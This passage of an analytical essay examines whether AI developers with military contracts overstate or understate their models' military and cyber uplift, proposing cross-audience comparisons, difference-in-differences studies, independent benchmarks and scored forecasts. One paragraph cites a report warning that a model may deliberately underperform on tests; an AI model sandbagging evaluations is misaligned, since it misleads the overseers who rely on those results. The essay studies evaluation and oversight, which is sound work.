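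Anthropic had other reasons to make these claims. Banks and software companies were potential customers for a model that finds flaws, and investors were paying attention. Bove (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that a funding round in May valued the company at $965 billion and that it was preparing to sell shares to the public. The staff may also have been alarmed by what they saw, and the later tests of exploit writing suggest they had reason to be.

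However, Anthropic could still hope to win back the Pentagon's business. The two sides had continued negotiating in early March, and a court had since limited the government's action. In its April announcement, Anthropic mentioned continuing talks with US officials about Mythos's "offensive and defensive cyber capabilities" and argued that the United States and its allies had to keep a decisive lead in AI. A company might well write the same thing to persuade the government that its models were indispensable.

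By June those hopes had probably faded, at least for Pentagon business. Hegseth posted that his department had thrown Anthropic out "forever". Other agencies were still possible customers, and some federal agencies regained access to Mythos 5 later that month. Bove writes that Anthropic still relied heavily on federal contracts. That is hard to reconcile with the estimates its executives gave the court in March, in which public-sector sales were a small share of revenue.

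It is therefore hard to tell from the April claims why the developer made them. A developer hoping to win back the Pentagon would stress how powerful its model was, and so would one that cared only about banks and investors. The April claims show that a developer with little current defense revenue to protect can make very large claims about an ability with military value.

OpenAI is a rough comparison because it had the Pentagon's business that spring. It released GPT-5.5 to the public with guardrails and gave vetted defenders a less restricted version, while Anthropic withheld a model that at first seemed only slightly better. If current defense revenue were the main reason for dramatic claims, OpenAI should have been the one making them. But OpenAI may have avoided such claims because they could have led to restrictions on a product it wanted to keep selling, or because its model really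 was less dangerous, as Epoch AI's later comparison suggests.

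## What evidence would tell understatement from overstatement?

A developer's claim about military uplift is the true uplift plus any bias, and outsiders see only the total. If a company says its model saves a planning staff 7 hours, the true saving might be 4 hours, which would make the claim an overstatement, or 10 hours, which would make it an understatement.

Opposite biases can also cancel out. Suppose a model saves 10 hours, but its developer tells buyers it saves 13 and regulators it saves 7. The developer has misled both audiences by 3 hours, but its claims average 10, so a researcher who pooled them would call the developer accurate.

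Comparing what the company told regulators with what it told buyers reveals the 6-hour gap, but not which figure was accurate. The company might have overstated the saving to buyers by 6 hours or understated it to regulators by the same amount. Researchers could settle that only by measuring the actual saving. Even then, civilian sales or investors might have caused the error, so researchers also need to know what similar companies without defense revenue say.

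### What each view predicts

The table gives the four views' predictions for seven kinds of evidence. Each prediction is about how companies with defense revenue should differ from similar companies without it.

| Evidence | Revenue leads to understatement | Revenue leads to overstatement | Direction depends on audience and threshold | Revenue is too small to matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaps between audiences | Everyone hears low claims | Everyone hears high claims | Buyers hear higher claims than regulators | Gaps are no larger than at other companies |
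| Changes around contracts | Claims fall after an award and rise after a loss | Claims rise after an award and fall after a loss | After an award, claims to buyers rise, and claims to regulators fall if a restriction would end the sales | No change |
| Claims minus outside measurements | Below zero | Above zero | Above zero for buyers, below zero for regulators near a threshold | No link with defense revenue |
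| Scores near thresholds | A cluster just below | Few just below, perhaps a cluster at or above | A cluster below if a restriction costs sales, at or above if it keeps out rivals | Clusters are no more common than at other companies |
| Domains tested and elicitation | Military tasks go untested or get weak elicitation | Impressive military tasks get strong elicitation | Strong elicitation in sales trials, weak in tests for regulators | Effort follows civilian demand and the law |
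| Costly acts | The company acts as if uplift were higher than it says | The company acts as if uplift were lower than it says | Its acts fit neither what buyers hear nor what regulators hear | Words and acts differ no more than at other companies |
| Internal estimates | Higher than published ones | Lower than published ones | Between what buyers and regulators hear | Any difference is unrelated to defense revenue |

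Most of the predictions in the last column are that researchers will find no difference. They would also find no difference if they had too little data, so failing to detect an effect is weak support for the fourth view unless the study could have detected a fairly small effect.

### Comparing claims with each other and with tests

To compare what developers tell different audiences, a researcher needs claims about the same model doing the same task at about the same time. Brochures, technical documents and court filings contain many of the public claims, but private claims are much harder to get. The Intercept obtained the Pentagon's 2025 contracts, but not the briefings they call for. A congressional auditor with security clearances could probably compare those briefings with the public claims.

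Research on stock analysts shows why developers' private claims matter. *Do Sell-Side Analysts Say “Buy” While Whispering “Sell”?* (Hirshleifer, Shi and Wu, 2024) discusses earlier research which found that analysts often make overly optimistic public recommendations, which get small investors to trade, but give fund managers useful information through personal contacts. If AI developers do the same, they overstate military uplift in public while giving the army sound advice. Someone who studied only the public claims would correctly find overstatement but would be wrong to conclude that it had misled the army.

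Researchers can already check claims about cyber attack against outside measurements, and more tests are coming. In August 2026 the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). Public tests of planning or targeting are much harder to find, and the Air Force's DASH experiments compared tools from several suppliers rather than checking one developer's claims.

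The outside test can be wrong too. Suppose a model saves 10 hours, but testers measure only 8 because of weak elicitation. An honest claim of 10 then looks like an overstatement, and a developer that understates the saving as 8 looks accurate. Such errors make overstatement seem more common than it is.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the science of evaluating such abilities as not fully mature and lists ways to make tests less likely to underestimate them. Testers can use a version of the model without refusals, give it tools or slightly modify its internal workings. A researcher could run the same test with and without these measures. If a developer's claim falls between the two results, whether it overstates or understates the model's abilities depends on which test better matches how the army uses the model.

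### Which tasks developers test, and how hard they try

If a developer understates military uplift by not testing for it, researchers have no false figure to check. They need instead a list of every test the company ran, including unpublished ones, and the staff time and computing power spent on each. Companies publish many results but rarely give outsiders such complete records.

The lack of a military test at one company proves little, because public tests cover dangerous abilities poorly. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) compared public benchmarks with the risks covered by the EU's AI Act and found that offensive cyber abilities made up 0.02% of the coverage, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear abilities 0.004%. A company that had tested targeting for years and stopped soon after winning a targeting contract would be more suspicious, although the work might have become classified.

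Outside researchers could measure how hard a developer tried to elicit a model's abilities by repeating the developer's tests with much more effort. If the extra effort raises the model's score by 2 points on programming and 20 points on choosing targets, the developer tried far less hard on targeting. That may be because most of its customers want programming, so the researchers should check whether the gap between the two gains is larger at companies with more defense revenue.

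With so few companies and such vague thresholds, test logs might be more informative than clusters of scores. They could show, for instance, that a company repeated 8 of the 10 tests that first came out above a threshold but only 1 of the 10 that came out below it. Companies have these logs, and a regulator could ask for them.

### Costly acts and internal estimates

Acts that cost a company money can show what it believes. If a company delays a release by two months at a cost of $400 million in sales, it probably thinks that the model is dangerous or that the publicity is worth more than that. But it may also be short of computing power, or the model may not be ready. Release dates are public, but outsiders usually have to rely on the company for the reasons behind them.

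A developer's willingness to accept liability could test its claim that a model provides little uplift. Suppose a developer says its model has only a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of contributing to a disaster costing $1 billion. Accepting liability would then cost it $100,000 a year on average. If it refuses even when a customer offers $1 million a year to cover the risk, it may think the danger is greater than it says. A cautious company might also refuse because it could not survive a $1 billion loss, so the test works better for smaller harms or with insurance.

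A buyer can use payment terms to test for overstatement. Suppose the army offers a developer either a fixed fee of $11,500 for each plan or $1,000 for every hour the model saves, as measured in a trial. A developer that expects to save 13 hours would choose payment per hour saved, for $13,000. If it says 13 but expects 10, it should take the fixed fee. The Pentagon could offer this choice in future prototype agreements.

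Defense revenue can also affect the costly acts. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) describes technology companies proposing ideas to keep receiving federal contracts while the White House worked with them on secret safety measures. A company that adds a safeguard to keep a contract may not believe that its model is dangerous. If the safeguard is secret, outsiders can't count it as evidence.

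Internal estimates would be the most direct evidence of deliberate misstatement. If engineers write that a model saves 10 hours and the company advertises 13, someone added three hours after the test. The Toshiba Machine and Livermore cases became much clearer once investigators could see internal papers. AI developers' internal papers mostly come out through lawsuits, official inquiries and leaks, which tend to concern companies already in trouble.

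Regular reports could give a less selective record. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) describes evidence developers could report on models they use in-house, including what those models cannot do. It warns that a model may deliberately do badly on tests, and that further training or new tools may later raise its abilities. These reports would mostly cover the risk of a model causing harm on its own initiative, but a regulator could ask for estimates of military uplift in the same way.

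Internal and published estimates may agree because both are biased, as they did in Moore and his co-authors' experiment. Matching figures in a company's files and its brochure are therefore good evidence against lying, but not against sincere error. Staff who expect a regulator to read their reports may also write them more carefully.

### Claims before and after a contract

The clearest test of whether defense revenue causes bias would follow companies before and after they win or lose it. Suppose a company's claims average 2 points above outside measurements in the year before a military contract and 5 points above in the year after, while the claims of a similar company without a contract go from 2 to 3 points above over the same period.

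The first company's overstatement grew by 3 points and the second's by 1. If the first company's would also have grown by 1 without the contract, it would have reached 3 instead of 5, so the contract explains 2 points. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. The companies don't need to start at the same level, but the method assumes that they would have changed by the same amount without the contract. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2022) explains this assumption, which is called "parallel trends".

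The method also assumes that the contract has no effect before it begins, but an AI company may start exaggerating when it bids. If hope of the contract had already added 1 of the first company's original 2 points, its claims would have gone from 1 to 2 without any prospect of military money, and defense revenue would explain 3 points. Researchers should therefore measure from when the company begins to seek military work, although that is much harder to date than an award.

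The comparison also works only if one company's contract doesn't affect the other company. But a competitor may exaggerate more to win the next contract. If the second company would otherwise have stayed at 2, its extra point is also an effect of the contract. The comparison wrongly subtracts that point and again gives 2 instead of 3.

The Pentagon's 2025 awards fit these assumptions badly. Four leading American developers received agreements within about a month of each other, which left few similar companies for comparison. Smaller or foreign developers might serve instead, but they have different customers and face different rules. Anything else that changed for the leading developers that summer, such as a new government policy or a jump in their models' capabilities, would also look like an effect of the contracts.

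With so few companies, chance results are common. If one of four similar companies has a contract, its claims will show the largest rise a quarter of the time even if contracts have no effect. In *Inference with few treated units*, Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich (2025) simulated a standard statistical test in which the treatment, which here would be a contract, had no effect, so the test should have reported one 5% of the time.

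| Units with the treatment | Units without it | False reports of an effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 84% |
| 2 | 100 | 35% |
| 3 | 100 | 22% |
| 4 | 100 | 16% |
| 5 | 100 | 15% |

The test is unreliable because we can't tell from one company's result how much that result might have varied by chance. The standard calculation treats this variation as zero, which makes the estimate look much more precise than it is. Some other methods estimate the variation from companies without contracts, but they often need many such companies, and they assume that claims vary about as much at companies with contracts as at those without.

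Treating the four awards as four separate experiments doesn't solve the problem, because the same events affected all four companies. Alvarez and Ferman (2020), in *Inference in Difference-in-Differences with Few Treated Units and Spatial Correlation*, found that some methods that work for one treated unit can fail when there are several treated units with correlated errors. They propose alternatives, but some require stronger assumptions or give wider ranges of uncertainty.

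Fast progress causes another difficulty, because without the contract the two companies might have changed by the same number of points or by the same percentage, but often not both. In the example, both companies start at 2, so the two assumptions give the same result. Suppose instead that the company without a contract goes from 4 to 6, while the company with one still goes from 2 to 5. If the company with the contract would have gained 2 points anyway, it would have reached 4, and the contract explains 1 point. If it would have grown by half anyway, it would have reached 3, and the contract explains 2 points.

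*When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?* (Roth and Sant'Anna, 2020) shows that the choice of scale is harmless only in fairly special conditions, such as when treatment is assigned at random or results would have stayed stable without it. The Pentagon didn't choose its suppliers at random, and AI developers' claims are unlikely to be stable while their models improve every few months.

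Researchers often check whether two groups moved together before the treatment. Roth and his co-authors warn that this check often misses real differences, especially with little data. A more cautious approach they describe assumes that, without the treatment, the groups would have drifted apart no faster afterward than they did before. If the gap between the two companies had changed by as much as 1.5 points in an earlier year, the contract in the original example explains between 0.5 and 3.5 points. That range still suggests that the contract increased overstatement, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

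Comparing one company's claims about two tasks might work better, because it avoids having to find a similar company. Suppose the company's claims about military planning exceed outside measurements by 2 points before a contract and 5 points after, while the gap for legal research goes from 2 to 3. General enthusiasm for a new model should affect both, so the extra 2-point rise for planning is more likely to come from the military work. This comparison still needs outside tests of both tasks before and after the contract, and nobody seems to have published them for planning.

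### What can look like bias

A military contract may give a company better information as well as money. Suppose tests on public tasks suggest that a model saves 6 hours, but staff with clearances see it save 10 hours on real missions. An honest claim of 10 hours will look 4 hours too high to everyone else. The company's claims will also rise after the contract, just as they would if it had begun exaggerating.

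Comparing what the company tells regulators with what it tells buyers would help a little. If the company has learned that the saving is 10 hours, it should raise its estimate for both. If it gives only buyers the higher figure, better information probably doesn't explain the increase, unless secrecy rules prevent the company from telling regulators. A researcher with access to the classified trials but no stake in the contract could check the figure directly.

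People can also mistake reliability for uplift. Suppose a model drafts 20 plans, four of which won't work, and using it saves the staff 10 hours even after checking every plan. A new version produces only one bad plan in 20, but the staff still have to check them all, so they save the same 10 hours. If the company advertises that the new version makes a quarter as many errors, its claim about reliability is true. Someone who recorded it as a claim of four times the uplift would wrongly count it as an overstatement.

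The same mistake can make Amodei's comment about autonomous weapons look like an understatement if someone reads it as a low estimate of uplift. Researchers should sort claims by what they describe before scoring them, preferably without knowing which company made each one.

Government testers may have their own interests because they also use the models. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reports that the National Security Agency, which spies on foreign communications, is taking a key role in the government's voluntary testing program, though its deputy director did not say which companies were taking part. The agency doesn't sell the models, so its tests count as outside measurements, but it could benefit from a model that is good at breaking into networks.

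That interest could push its reports either way. An agency that wanted to keep using a model might play down its dangers when reporting to officials who could restrict it. One that wanted a larger budget or controls on exports to rivals might stress the model's power. The Army's defense of Patriot's results shows that a buyer's figures can be badly wrong. If a spy agency, a civilian institute and a university all tested the same version and got similar scores, the interests of any one of them would matter much less. Researchers would need the agency's results to make that comparison, but the agency may have good reasons to keep them secret.

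### Live benchmarks as a yardstick

Gupta and Reddie propose a system of outside tests that could fill some of these gaps. They want officials to judge an AI system by effects such as causing harm or giving one side an advantage in war, instead of by the computing power used to train it. Their tests would cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyber attacks, and military functions such as finding targets.

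Each benchmark would specify the data, scoring, conditions and hardware. In a targeting test, for example, a system might search images for missile launchers while testers degrade the picture. Suppose the images contain 160 launchers and the system marks 100 objects, 80 of them correctly. Its precision is 80%, because 80 of its 100 marks are right, and its recall is 50%, because it found half the launchers. A developer that advertised "80% accuracy" would leave out the 80 launchers the system missed.

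Gupta and Reddie distinguish knowing about a weapon from being able to produce one. They criticize the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark for mostly testing knowledge. A chemistry test of the kind they prefer would measure whether a system could design a new toxic molecule or a workable way to make it. A cyber test would measure the number of successful exploits and how long each took.

Researchers would keep the benchmarks "live" by continuing to test new systems. Chipmakers and owners of large datasets would have to give evaluators limited access, and academics and trusted outsiders would try to build the most capable systems they could from those resources. If a dangerous ability turned up on cheaper hardware, officials would update the threshold. A secure branch of the National AI Research Resource, a public computing program, would host companies' models on machines cut off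 from other networks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation would design and run the tests.

This system was designed for setting controls, but it could also detect bias if developers had to predict their scores before each test. A company that predicted 60% and scored 75% would have understated its model's performance by 15 percentage points. One low prediction could be chance, but a company that predicted too low on 18 of 20 tests would probably be biased or very cautious. Researchers could then check whether companies with more defense revenue made larger errors or erred in a different direction.

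The predictions would be less useful if a low score helped the company. Under the proposal, a company that wants to deploy or export an advanced ability has to show that the ability doesn't materially increase risk. The company then has a reason to predict a low score and to test the model in a way that produces one, which would make the prediction look accurate. Independent testers would therefore need to do the elicitation themselves.

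A benchmark score also doesn't measure uplift, because a system that finds half the launchers adds nothing if analysts already find the same ones just as quickly. A trial with a control group of analysts would cost much more than testing the software alone, so officials might reserve it for the highest-scoring systems.

Gupta and Reddie acknowledge that central testing could become a bottleneck and that developers could tailor systems to the tests. They want evaluators to be independent of the companies, and they want independent researchers and civil society to help govern the system. Their paper discloses support from the US Defense Department and an industry program at Berkeley. They would want an evaluator to disclose ties like these, but the ties don't discredit their proposal.

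Parts of such a system have begun to appear. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a government service that grades models in selected areas using exclusive data, which should make it harder for developers to train on the answers. In October, Scale published DualChem, a benchmark for judging chemistry risks made in partnership with a federal testing center (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). Neither is an ongoing test of how much AI helps a military staff.

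### Scoring dated forecasts

Forecasts make it possible to check developers' claims without access to their models today. A developer might predict that by December 2027 a military staff using its model will prepare an approved plan 30% faster than a staff without it. If the gain is 20%, the forecast overstated it by 10 percentage points. Nobody can score a claim that AI will "transform warfare," because it has no date or measure.

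Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, show that forecasts can be scored even after decades. They collected 81 forecasts from the 1990s about ground warfare technology in 2020. Ten senior US Army scientists judged them from public information, mostly as right or wrong but sometimes with partial credit. The average score was 0.76 out of 1. Forecasts about information technology, such as sensors and cyber warfare, averaged 0.87, and those about physical technology, such as guns and vehicles, averaged 0.65.

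These figures measure whether a technology existed, not whether it gave an army an advantage. A forecast counted as true if any technologically developed country had a tested system, a product on sale or even an experimental version in use. A forecast of a drone that worked but was of no military use would count as true, so a forecaster could score well and still greatly overstate military uplift.

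The scoring method also affects how accurate forecasts appear. Kott and Perconti removed phrases such as "it is possible" and scored the forecasts as firm predictions, which can make a careful forecaster look overconfident. Their score was 0.76 by averaging, 0.81 by counting forecasts that were at least half right, and 0.89 by counting those that pointed to promising research. An earlier study they cite found only 14% of long-term forecasts successful, but it required the predicted event to happen close to a stated year. Developers should therefore give probabilities and agree on the scoring rules in advance.

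Developers' errors also need to be compared with those of forecasters who have nothing to sell. If independent forecasters had expected a gain of 35% in the planning example, the developer's forecast of 30% would still have been too high, but by less than theirs. It would then be hard to blame defense revenue for the developer's overstatement, because forecasters without that revenue overstated the gain more.

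Recent AI forecasts have more often been too low than too high. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, was 40%, and models reached 40.7%. On Cybench, a test of hacking ability, the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. A developer whose Cybench forecast was equally low might seem to be hiding a military ability when it had only made the same error as the median forecaster.

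Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that company leaders were a little too optimistic about AI progress over the previous 18 months, while AI experts, the public and people with strong forecasting records underestimated it. Todd's rule of thumb is that what leaders predicted would take six months took between six and 18 months. This is some evidence that companies lean toward overstatement, but the forecasts were about AI progress in general, and Todd didn't compare leaders with more and less defense revenue.

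Scored forecasts can also miss understatement, because forecasters choose what to predict. Kott and Perconti didn't count technologies that appeared without having been forecast, which they call a serious limitation. Similarly, if a developer never predicts how much its model will help with targeting, it can't be scored as having understated that help. Officials could avoid this by asking every developer the same questions, including ones about abilities it would rather not discuss.

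The Pentagon may already have some suitable forecasts. The Intercept's documents show that its 2025 agreements with AI developers allow for briefings with "projections of future trends in frontier AI maturation". If the developers gave dates and figures, the Pentagon could score the forecasts within a few years and compare them with what the developers told regulators and investors at the time.
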